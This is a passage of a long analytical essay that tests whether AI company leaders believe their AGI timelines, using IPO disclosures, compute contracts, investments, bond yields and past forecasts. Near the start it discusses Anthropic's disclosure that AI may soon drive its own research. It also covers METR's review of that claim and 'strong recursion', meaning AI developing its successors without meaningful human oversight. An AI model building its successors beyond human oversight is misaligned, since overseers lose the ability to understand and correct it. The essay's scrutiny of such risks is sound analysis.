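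The rest of the passage, which Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) gives at length in Spanish, narrows the claim. Anthropic based the statement on internal estimates and on what it expected of future models, not current ones. It said it didn't expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build successive generations of frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, if that ever became technically possible. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that the company had not classified any current model as past the threshold and was still evaluating the data. Anthropic also admitted that it had sometimes noticed a large acceleration only after it had happened.

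Anthropic seems to want a loop in which AI does most of the work and people still decide what happens next. *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, draws a similar line between "weak recursion", in which a technology is a key input into making more of it, and "strong recursion", in which AI controls the development of its successors with little or no human oversight. The paper supports the first and calls for laws against the second. On this reading, Anthropic's business plan doesn't contradict Amodei's later statement that the full version would be dangerous for any company to attempt.

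The amendment also reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributions in September, and that the average engineer added over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. That doesn't necessarily mean engineers achieved 45 times as much. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

Anthropic's earlier documents sound more cautious. In an August risk report, the company told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In September it published a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Opus 5.5. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card put the speedup at 1.5 times or more and did not find a sustained doubling. Six weeks later the company told investors that it might be about to reach the threshold.

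The statements don't contradict each other, because the system card concerned what had already happened and the amendment concerned what was coming. But Anthropic had been less certain in private than it sounded in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the risk report gave a central estimate of an acceleration just below a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

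On 5 November, three days after the amendment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". In a comment that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed that threshold.

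If she is right, "may imminently" described something that had already happened, and securities lawyers worry about disclosures that present past events as future possibilities. Anthropic's statement that it hadn't yet classified any model as past the threshold gives it some protection, but a court would want to know what its staff believed on the day the registration took effect.

But the policy counts only acceleration "attributable to AI", and Anthropic has also been buying far more computing power. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, "with substantial uncertainty". If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, just short of the threshold. The overall pace could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3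 times the old rate, so these figures don't show whether Anthropic has reached the threshold.

Outsiders can't do much better. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying they were commercially necessary and kept other labs from getting "a roadmap" for going faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

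The next amendment, on 10 November, set a price range of $70 to $78 a share and disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing (Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026)). The shares began trading on 19 November.

### Disclosure or salesmanship

The State of AI, a website that follows the industry, argues that the law forced Anthropic to be candid. For five years, it says, existential risk was "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because it set the company apart as the lab that cared about safety. Risk factors are different, it argues, because managers disclose them under legal liability to people deciding whether to buy the shares. The liability is real, but the argument overlooks that Anthropic had much more to fear from leaving a danger out than from exaggerating one.

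Others see a sales pitch. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported in June that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", and that the company had suggested, days after filing its confidential draft, that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تقر في وثيقة الاكتتاب بقربها من الذكاء الاصطناعي المحسِّن لنفسه*, an Arabic report on the amendment, cites sceptics who say that the amendment mixes disclosure with marketing, and that talk of a model that builds itself may be part of the marketing. Salvaggio calls the "intelligence explosion" one of the promises of the AI boom.

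Anthropic had reason to want to excite investors that week. In the same amendment, it reported that quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and that it had gone from an operating profit to an operating loss. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* says that large investors were urging the company to accept a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion instead of the $2 trillion under discussion. A risk factor can also promote the company. If it warns that the company's technology may soon advance dangerously fast, investors can read that as a promise of rapid progress, and the company is unlikely to be sued if the danger never comes.

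The placement doesn't help to choose between the two explanations, since both a reluctant company and a boastful one would put the sentence there. The timing helps more, because METR was about to publish an estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which is close to the company's own threshold. METR had been working with Anthropic for months, so the company would have known roughly what was coming. If the S-1 had left out that threshold, a shareholder could later have asked why METR's readers knew more than the people buying the stock.

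The August report also fits poorly with hype. Anthropic had already filed its draft S-1, and it privately estimated that AI had multiplied its pace by just under two. A company trying to create excitement would have told the public that AI had roughly doubled its pace, but Anthropic said it hadn't. It had another reason to round down, because reaching its own threshold would have invited questions about whether its safeguards were ready. That motive differs from the one critics of doom marketing have in mind.

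If Anthropic hoped the passage would raise the price, it was disappointed. The top of the price range it set eight days later valued the company at about $1.02 trillion. But technology shares had been falling for weeks, so the price doesn't show how investors reacted to the passage.

Forced disclosure better explains why the sentence appeared when it did. There is also fairly good evidence that Anthropic believed its claim that AI would soon double the speed of its research. The company had written down similar estimates in private, where they could not have helped sell shares to the public. Faster research is a reason to expect AGI sooner, but how much sooner depends on how much research remains, which the threshold does not measure.

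No one can yet test OpenAI's claims this way. The company also plans to list its shares, and in September Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named the law firms working on the offering. But according to KJZZ, Altman has ruled out a listing this year as "ill-advised" while concern about AI safety is so high. Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, its forecasts don't carry this kind of liability.

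### Nvidia's reports and earnings calls

Nvidia has been publicly traded since 1999, so it is subject to the milder rules for annual reports and earnings calls. Those rules don't require it to say when it expects AGI, but it must tell investors what could reduce its sales. Its filings on that subject mostly match what Huang says in interviews.

In its annual report for the year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia warned that AI raises legal, social and ethical problems that could slow its adoption. It also said that concern about AI's risks had already led governments to restrict products like its own and could lead to more restrictions. Fear of AI can therefore hurt Nvidia's business whether or not the fear is justified. Huang made much the same point to Axios in July 2026. This consistency suggests he means it, although a chief executive who privately feared AI would also want customers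 to stay calm.

Nvidia is more guarded about demand in writing than Huang is in public. It told investors in the same report that it could misjudge how many chips customers will want. Every large chipmaker gives this warning, so it is almost no evidence of what Nvidia believes. Nvidia also reported that three direct customers accounted for 12%, 11% and 11% of its revenue. Direct customers are often manufacturers that build servers for other companies, so these figures don't show how much of its revenue depends on any one cloud company or AI lab.

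Huang was much bolder on an earnings call in August 2025, when he told analysts to expect $3 trillion to $4 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure by the end of the decade. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the view that AI will change the economy only slowly. But companies could spend that much to use today's kind of AI much more widely, so an investor could accept Huang's figure and still expect AGI in 2050.

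Nvidia's forecasts to investors are narrower and easier to check than what Huang tells officials. In November 2026 Kress told investors that Nvidia could meet its revenue forecast for the next quarter without any data-center sales to China. Huang has told officials that losing China would damage Nvidia and American leadership. Both can be true, because Huang is talking about which chips programmers will use years from now, and Kress was talking about one quarter in which other buyers were waiting. Officials who want to know how urgently Nvidia needs the Chinese market should give more weight to Kress, because shareholders will soon find out whether she was right.

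Huang's best-known remarks carry almost no legal risk, even though Rule 10b-5 can apply to a post on X as well as to an annual report. His claim that there is a "0% chance" the world will end by 2030 is specific, but no shareholder could sue over it if the world did end. "AGI has arrived" is too vague for a shareholder to prove false, particularly since Huang counts a safe self-driving car as superintelligent in its domain.

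## What their spending and investments show

A lab that expects AGI in three years needs a great deal of computing power, but so does a lab that only expects to sell a very popular product. A company's purchases are therefore evidence of its beliefs about AGI only if it would have bought something different, or on different terms, without those beliefs.

A lab that was sure of AGI by 2029 would try to get as many chips as possible before then and worry less about what it owed in 2035. It would also rather borrow than sell shares that it expected to be worth far more soon. A lab that privately doubted its own forecasts would look for contracts it could cancel. If Huang secretly expected AGI within a few years, he would have reason to take large stakes in the labs, or to keep some chips and rent them out, instead of selling nearly all of them at today's prices. If he expected demand for AI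 to collapse, he would avoid promising to buy parts years ahead.

### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's computing contracts range from about $450 billion to $900.9 billion. They come from successive versions of its S-1 and count different things.

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Draft S-1 seen by The Wall Street Journal | Cloud agreements over seven to ten years |
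| $518 billion | Earlier draft seen by Reuters | Six partners, including chips leased through Broadcom |
| $782–807 billion | Public S-1 of 26 October | Nine sets of deals, including chips due in 2028–2031 |
| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November | All purchase commitments and leases, some running to 2045 |

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report, breaks down the $518 billion total: $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $84.5 billion for Musk's xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. The Wall Street Journal's $450 billion total excludes the Broadcom leases. Including them brings it above $600 billion, and Anthropic was discussing another $150 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. That would bring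 the total close to the roughly $800 billion that thezvi and others took from the public S-1.

The $800 billion is not a debt. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that it mixes fixed obligations with spending that may never happen. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the terms of each deal, which allow a rough division:

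- Anthropic must pay about $431 billion to Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, unless the supplier fails to keep its side of the contract.
- It owes up to $86 billion to two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, but can escape much of this if they don't deliver.
- It can cancel its deal with SpaceX, xAI's parent, which has grown to as much as $120.5 billion. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can leave on 90 days' notice.
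- Another $145 billion to $170 billion has no fixed amount or no published exit terms. Most of it is for Google-designed chips that arrive from 2028.

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows how misleading a headline total can be, because Anthropic can end the deal early. Hindustan Times quotes Anthropic as saying it will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which it expects in December. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay roughly $20 billion after that date and avoid most of the rest.

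Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its $431 billion in binding obligations is more than three times that, but falls due over many years. Observer reports that Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, and its revenue in the third quarter was already running at about $68 billion a year. The share offering and a private sale to business partners then raised up to $107.3 billion more, before fees and the part that went to existing shareholders. Anthropic can therefore comfortably meet the first year's obligations without AGI or anything like it.

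Anthropic's ability to pay for the later years of its computing deals depends on revenue growth. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing in the third quarter. To keep to that share, it would need revenue of about $178 billion a year, or 2.6 times the current rate. It would reach that level in two years by growing 62% a year, and its revenue grew about twelvefold in the past year.

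The contracts are good evidence that Anthropic's managers don't expect demand for AI to collapse. Roughly 80% of the $518 billion was binding, and Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) describes suppliers who insisted on payment whether or not Anthropic used what it bought. A company that only wanted to look confident could have announced a plan and signed less. But a manager who expected Claude to become a tool every office would pay for, like the spreadsheet, might have signed the same contracts as one who expected AGI in 2029.

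The schedule doesn't help to tell them apart either. Less than 8% of the $900.9 billion is due in the first year, and some of the agreements last twenty years. Anthropic might accept this schedule even if it expected AGI by 2029, because chips are too scarce for it to simply move its orders forward, and the owner of a new data center wants a tenant who will stay.

Anthropic's use of the computers it already has is more informative. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic used at least two-thirds of its computing for training, research and its own staff's use of Claude, and at most 27% for serving customers. Customers wanted more than it could supply, and Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run the models. A company that thought its models were near their limit would have moved computers from research to customers to earn more. Anthropic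 evidently expects much better models. But it would need them even if AGI were thirty years off, because customers can switch to a rival's model within days.

### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so outsiders can't divide its plans into binding and cancelable sums in the same way. Its best-known project, Stargate, is a $500 billion plan whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, according to CNA. That is about as large as Anthropic's September total, but OpenAI would pay only part of it.

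In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The second figure covers fewer years, so the annual average fell by less than the total, from $175 billion to about $120 billion, or nearly a third. Even that may overstate the change, because spending on data centers usually starts low and rises, so more than an equal share of the $1.4 trillion would have been spent in the years after 2030.

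OpenAI may have lowered its figure because it became less confident about AGI, because lenders balked, or because it concluded that nobody could build the data centers so fast. It may also never have been bound to spend the larger sum. If so, Altman's $1.4 trillion was more like a public forecast than a purchase, and OpenAI could drop it with little consequence beyond some embarrassment.

### Why someone who expects AGI might order less

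Critics have asked Amodei why, if he thinks AI will soon outperform Nobel laureates, he doesn't buy every chip he can. He said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026 that a lab has to order data centers a year or two before it can use them. He said that if Anthropic ordered enough capacity for revenue to keep growing tenfold a year, and the growth came a year late or was only fivefold, the company would go bankrupt.

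An executive who didn't believe his own forecasts could give the same answer, so it needs checking. A hypothetical lab must decide today how much computing power to have in two years. Each unit costs $1 billion whether or not anyone uses it, and brings in $2 billion if customers use it. That return is close to the $2.08 of revenue Anthropic earned per dollar of computing in the second quarter of 2026. The demand figures are invented. If AGI hasn't arrived in two years, there is a 75% chance that customers will want 100 units and a 25% chance that they will want only 50. If it has arrived, they will want 400.

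The lab's average profit, in billions of dollars, depends on how likely AGI is and how much the lab orders:

| Chance of AGI within two years | Order 50 | Order 100 | Order 230 | Order 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | **75** | −55 | −225 |
| 20% | 50 | **80** | 2 | −100 |
| 40% | 50 | **85** | 59 | 25 |
| 60% | 50 | 90 | 116 | **150** |

Suppose a company's first 100 units of computing are profitable even without AGI, while each further unit earns $1 billion if AGI comes and loses $1 billion if it doesn't. A further unit is then worth ordering only if the chance of AGI is above 50%. An executive who thinks AGI is impossible would order 100 units, and so would one who gives it a 40% chance, even though the second thinks the world might change completely before the computers are switched on.

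The risk of bankruptcy further widens the range of beliefs that fit the same order. If the chance of AGI is 60%, an order of 400 units has the highest average profit, but also a 40% chance of losing $200 billion or more. A lab with $130 billion in the bank, about what Anthropic has, can order at most 230 units and be sure of surviving. If customers want only 50, it takes in $100 billion, pays $230 billion and has nothing left. A cautious executive would therefore order 230 units whether they put the chance of AGI at 51% or 99%.

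According to Anthropic's filing, the company rents extra computing at short notice, for a higher price, when demand exceeds what it has ordered. If the lab in the example could do this for $1.5 billion a unit, ordering too little would cost it only an extra half a billion dollars per missing unit, and a larger order would be worthwhile only if the chance of AGI exceeded 67%. However, there might be little computing left to rent if AGI had just arrived and every company wanted more.

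The example is also about AGI within two years, but a timeline of up to five years counts as short. Someone certain that AGI will come in exactly four years should place the same order for 2028 as a sceptic. Amodei's explanation is therefore sound, and modest orders are weak evidence that he is insincere.

His caution is evidence that he didn't believe both that AGI was almost here and that whoever built it first would take nearly everything. A lab that believed both should be willing to risk bankruptcy, since coming second would ruin it anyway. Anthropic didn't behave that way. At the end of 2025 its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, were about $55 billion, and it was short of computing power for much of 2026.

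Those commitments reached $265.6 billion by the middle of 2026, and Tom's Hardware counts about $245 billion in new minimum commitments since then, this time including leases. Anthropic's revenue is a better explanation for the jump than a new forecast. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times what it had been a year earlier, while Amodei had been saying since 2024 that very powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026. Anthropic seems to base how much it buys mainly on its revenue.

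### Nvidia's stakes in its own customers

Nvidia has put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems, but the following February it agreed to invest only $30 billion. In November 2025 it promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which in the same announcement committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. A year later it joined AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft and the chip manufacturer TSMC in the $26 billion private sale of Anthropic's shares.

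Nvidia has also backed smaller cloud companies that rent out its chips, including Nscale and Lambda, which both now supply Anthropic. In 2025 it promised another of these companies, CoreWeave, to pay for capacity that went unsold, under an agreement initially worth $6.3 billion that runs until 2032.

Nvidia could be investing in the labs because it secretly believes in AGI, or just to sell more chips. Its gross margin is about 75%, so if a $10 billion investment leads a lab to buy $10 billion of chips that it wouldn't otherwise have bought, Nvidia gets $7.5 billion back as gross profit and still owns the shares. It then comes out ahead if the shares keep more than a quarter of their value, whether or not anyone at Nvidia believes in AGI.

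But this calculation assumes that the investment creates sales. In 2026 it probably created few, because Nvidia could have sold every chip it made to other buyers. Competition better explains the investment, because a stake in Anthropic gives Nvidia some influence with a customer that can buy chips elsewhere. Much of Anthropic's binding spending is for Google's TPU chips, which Broadcom helps design. Anthropic's SpaceX deal uses Nvidia chips, but Anthropic can cancel it.

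Broadcom does much more than Nvidia to help finance Anthropic's equipment. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays a Fortune report, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic to lease. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has to cover up to about $43 billion of the lenders' loss. Broadcom may also accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares, instead of cash for the lease. The analyst Gil Luria told Fortune that Broadcom needs such arrangements to compete with Nvidia, which also supports financing for some large buyers. Competition between chip sellers is enough to explain why both companies support their customers' financing.

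The guarantees do show that the sellers believe in ordinary demand. Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave costs it nothing if customers keep renting chips and becomes expensive if they stop, so a company that expected the boom to end soon would have avoided it. Nvidia's orders to its suppliers show the same belief. Tom's Hardware reports that these commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter and to $390 billion in the next, with most of the latest increase coming from multiyear memory contracts. Nvidia expects to pay $272 billion of the total by January 2028.

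This is a large bet, but it covers only about the next fourteen months, and Nvidia can already see many of its customers' plans for that period. Nvidia would make the same bet whether Huang expected AGI in 2028 or never.

Nvidia also returns a lot of money to its shareholders. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor*, a Turkish report, says the board authorized another $150 billion of share buybacks in September 2026 and that the company paid out $28.1 billion in buybacks and dividends in the quarter ending in October. That was 43% of its profit for the quarter and nearly as much as the $30 billion investment in OpenAI.

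Nvidia's share buybacks are weak evidence that Huang means what he says. If he privately thought that a lab was about to build the most valuable technology in history, he would have had reason to spend that money on a larger stake in the lab instead. But Nvidia's own shares would also soar if AGI made chips more valuable, so someone who believed in AGI could see a buyback as a way to bet on it. Large stakes in the labs would also upset regulators and Nvidia's other customers, some of whom compete with the labs.

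The smaller investment in OpenAI is just as ambiguous. Huang may have doubted AGI, doubted that OpenAI could pay its bills, or tired of hearing that Nvidia was funding its own sales.

### Spending out of fear

The largest technology companies spend so much on AI that some analysts treat the spending as a forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND, calls this the "market weight signal". It notes that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, and regards this spending as "skin in the game" that earlier waves of enthusiasm lacked. Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade.

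They then give three reasons for caution. The firms that invest the most are often the ones that make the boldest claims about timelines, so their forecasts and spending reinforce each other and shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence. A firm may also spend because it would be catastrophic for a competitor to reach AGI first, even if it doubts that anyone will. And a few very rich companies may invest in AI partly because they have few comparably attractive places to put their money.

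The second reason is the strongest, and it can justify the spending even for a company that thinks AGI is unlikely. Suppose a company has a business worth $2 trillion and would lose all of it if a rival built AGI and the company had nothing comparable. If $100 billion of data centers would prevent that loss, they are worth building as long as the chance of AGI is above 5%. The company's directors could be 90% sure that the labs are wrong and still approve the money. A similar fear, of Google's lead, helped motivate Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI.

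The charge of circularity fits some companies better than others. The four in RAND's figure don't include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose forecasts the review quotes to illustrate the point. Microsoft's Nadella spent enormous sums while saying he wasn't worried about AGI arriving fast. But contracts and shareholdings tie the spenders to the forecasters. Amazon and Google each own Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at its public offering price, and Anthropic has promised each of them at least $110 billion. If Anthropic's forecasts raise its share price, Amazon and Google become richer, and Anthropic can raise more money, some of which it spends on their computers. Treating the three companies' spending as independent judgments will therefore overestimate how many people have been convinced.

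The circular investments are consistent with sincere forecasts, because people who believe in AGI would make the same deals to get investors who own data centers.

### What bond investors seem to expect

Investors outside the labs and Nvidia also have money at stake, and the bond market may reflect what they expect. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that if investors thought AI would soon make everyone rich or kill everyone, long-term interest rates would rise. People who expect to be far richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save today, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

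In a simple version of the theory, and after allowing for inflation,

interest rate ≈ impatience + economic growth + yearly chance of extinction

With impatience of 1% and growth of 1.8%, the rate is about 2.8%. If everyone were sure that AI would raise growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. If growth stayed at 1.8% but everyone believed there was a 10% chance of extinction each year, the rate would be about 12.8%.

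*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), the source of the growth and impatience figures, gives another reason for rates to rise. Maresca assumes that when AI takes over human work, the earnings go to whoever owns the AI, and richer households get a larger share. Everyone therefore wants to own as much capital as possible when that happens. Nobody will lend money at 3% if holding it as capital would also give them a share of AI's earnings. Using published forecasts of when such AI will arrive, he calculates that one-year rates would be 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

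Actual rates have been nowhere near that. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) gives an average of about 4.25% for long-term US government bonds in 2023 and 2024, before adjusting for inflation. So either most investors don't expect AI to transform the economy soon, or they expect it but don't act as the models assume. Maresca notes that his forecasts come from people who follow AI closely, and that the average household probably expects life to go on much as before.

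In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for smaller movements in bond yields, the interest rates that bonds pay at their market price, around the dates when leading labs released new models. Yields fell, though they should have risen if each release had convinced investors that AGI was nearer. According to Björkegren's summary, the releases of 2023 and 2024 together left long-term yields about 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been. In the same theory, this would mean that investors had cut their estimate of the yearly chance of "bliss" or "doom" by about 3 percentage points, while online forecasters were moving their dates for AGI closer.

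Nearly all the models in that study were proprietary, or "closed", so Björkegren added "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify. His sample has 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and 2025. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points in the thirty or so trading days around a typical closed release, and rose by about the same amount around a typical open one. Across all the releases, the effect was close to zero.

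This makes it hard to treat yields as a measure of when investors expect AGI, because open and closed models use similar technology and online forecasts of AGI moved by similar amounts around both. Björkegren also found no clear link between the movement in yields and how good the model was. Perhaps investors were reacting to who would profit from AI, or expected companies to borrow more to run open models on their own computers. The release dates may also have coincided with other economic news. Chance is hard to rule out too, with 47 releases, many of them close together.

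Share prices combine the chance of AGI with its value, so they don't settle the question. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue. Suppose investors think AGI would be worth $10 trillion to Anthropic in three years and want a return of 15% a year. Then they can't think the chance of AGI is more than about 30%, or less if they also value today's business. If they think AGI would be worth $50 trillion, the limit is about 6%.

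These prices don't show what Amodei, Altman or Huang believes. Pension funds, banks and foreign governments own most of the bonds, and the heads of AI companies could all bet their fortunes on AGI without noticeably moving the rate on US government debt. Rates could be low because investors doubt the executives' forecasts, whether or not the executives believe them. Low rates do suggest that the labs' forecasts haven't persuaded financial markets in general, but a lab needs to persuade only the much smaller group that buys its shares.

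Executives' personal finances would be a closer test of what they believe. Someone who expected AGI by 2030, and thought it would bring either abundance or extinction, would gladly take out a thirty-year fixed-rate loan today and be slow to sell shares in the company he thought would build it. Anthropic's co-founders agreed not to sell their shares for up to a year after the public offering, so for most of 2027 their holdings will be weak evidence of what they expect.

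## Whether the forecasts and the definitions of AGI stay the same over time

Outsiders can look up what the heads of AI companies have said about AGI over the years, though they can't see how these people invest their own money. It matters whether their forecasts changed with their companies' needs or with the evidence, but these causes are hard to tell apart because investors also react to what AI does.

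Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, collects several forecasts from lab leaders and argues that money influences their timing. These are the main ones since 2009, along with others from Huang and the labs:

| Date | Speaker and audience | Forecast | What would count | Nearest funding or policy event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | Shane Legg, to a meeting in London | A scenario for the early 2020s | "Machine super intelligence" | Legg and Hassabis founded DeepMind the next year |
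| December 2011 | Legg, in a blog post | Likeliest year 2025, mean 2028 | Human-level AGI | Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 |
| March 2024 | Huang, at a Stanford economic forum | Five years | AI does well on every human test | Nvidia's value reached $2 trillion that day |
| September 2024 | Altman, on his blog | "A few thousand days" | Superintelligence | OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in early October |
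| Autumn 2024 | Hassabis, in public remarks | "As soon as 10 years" | Human-level AI | None (Google funds his lab) |
| October 2024 | Amodei, in an essay | As early as 2026, or much later | AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | Amazon invested another $4 billion in November |
| January 2025 | Altman, on his blog | No date, but OpenAI knows how to build it | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" | OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate that month |
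| January 2025 | Amodei, in an interview | Two to three years | "Powerful capabilities" | Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March |
| January 2025 | Hassabis, in an interview | "Probably three to five years" | Human-level AI | None |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, to the White House | Late 2026 or early 2027 | AI that matches Nobel laureates in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks | The Trump administration was writing its AI Action Plan |
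| June 2025 | Hassabis, in a magazine interview | "Will begin to happen in 2030" | Unclear | None |
| March 2026 | Huang, on a podcast | "It's now" | AI that can start and run a company worth over $1 billion | Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February |
| September 2026 | Huang, on X | "AGI has arrived" | He gave no definition | OpenAI had just launched GPT-6 Astra |
| November 2026 | Amodei, in an essay | "Near future" | AI that builds its successor without people | Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days earlier |
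| November 2026 | Altman and Brockman, in a joint article | No date | Superintelligence | OpenAI had put off listing its shares |

Two of these speakers can give dates years apart without disagreeing, because they are predicting different things. Two thousand days from Altman's September 2024 post is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032, but he was talking about superintelligence, which most people in the field expect after AGI. His latest article doesn't give a date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want labs to agree on safeguards before each step up in intelligence.

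When Hassabis mentioned 2030 in the interview, he seems to have been giving a date for the age of abundance that he hopes AGI will bring, since the remark follows a passage about people travelling to the stars. Belsunces Gonçalves takes it as Hassabis's date for AGI itself.

### Legg's forecast and his colleagues

Shane Legg presented a forecast on Halloween 2009, the year before he founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, in a talk to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes his last slide, which set out a scenario for the early 2020s.

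On the last day of 2011 he wrote that he was "once again" leaving his prediction for human-level AGI unchanged, assuming nothing like a nuclear war intervened. He gave it as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, with a peak in 2025 and a mean of 2028. If the curve starts on the day he wrote, the chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2027, though people usually report his forecast as a 50% chance by 2028. He would have put the chance of AGI before 2020 at roughly 5%, and the chance that it would take until 2040 or later at slightly less.

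Legg had a commercial interest in the 2011 forecast, because DeepMind was already a year old and needed investors who believed in AGI. His 2009 talk is better evidence of a disinterested forecast because it predates the company. Legg also told TIME that he had first made the prediction more than two decades before their interview, though this is his own recollection. By October 2023, nearly ten years after Google bought DeepMind, the forecast had become very valuable to his employer, and he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028.

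Legg's unchanged forecast is good evidence that he believes what he says, but weaker evidence that he reasons well, since someone known for a forecast may be reluctant to give it up. Between 2011 and 2023, neural networks went from a minority interest to the basis of the whole AI industry. A forecaster who was paying attention should have changed his date unless he had expected roughly that.

Legg told TIME that he often talked to people about how soon AGI might come, and about its dangers, to "see how they react". Many found the idea "completely bonkers". He thought being comfortable with such ideas was an important quality in a person. If he chose colleagues partly this way, DeepMind's early staff were probably sincere about AGI, but their agreement with him adds little evidence beyond his own opinion. In Barfield (2025), *Startups and academics clash*, Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge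 University suggests a similar explanation for the gap between academics and the labs, which is that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies that use them.

Hassabis founded DeepMind with Legg, who was already telling audiences to prepare for superhuman machines in the 2020s. Hassabis must have taken the idea seriously, but that doesn't show what date he had in mind, and his own forecasts have moved much more than Legg's. Legg's record is little evidence of what Altman or Amodei believe, since they didn't work with him. But it shows that short timelines are older than the present boom, so nobody can have invented them to finance it.

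### Do timelines follow funding?

Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a case of "deep hype", meaning promises so grand and distant that nobody can check them, even as they keep attracting money. He claims that the labs' timelines often shift because of fundraising, pressure from competitors or the wish to stay ahead. The German AI researcher Kristian Kersting made a similar point to Barfield, saying that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". *Deep Hype* is a theoretical paper that lists some forecasts alongside some investments but doesn't test whether they are correlated.

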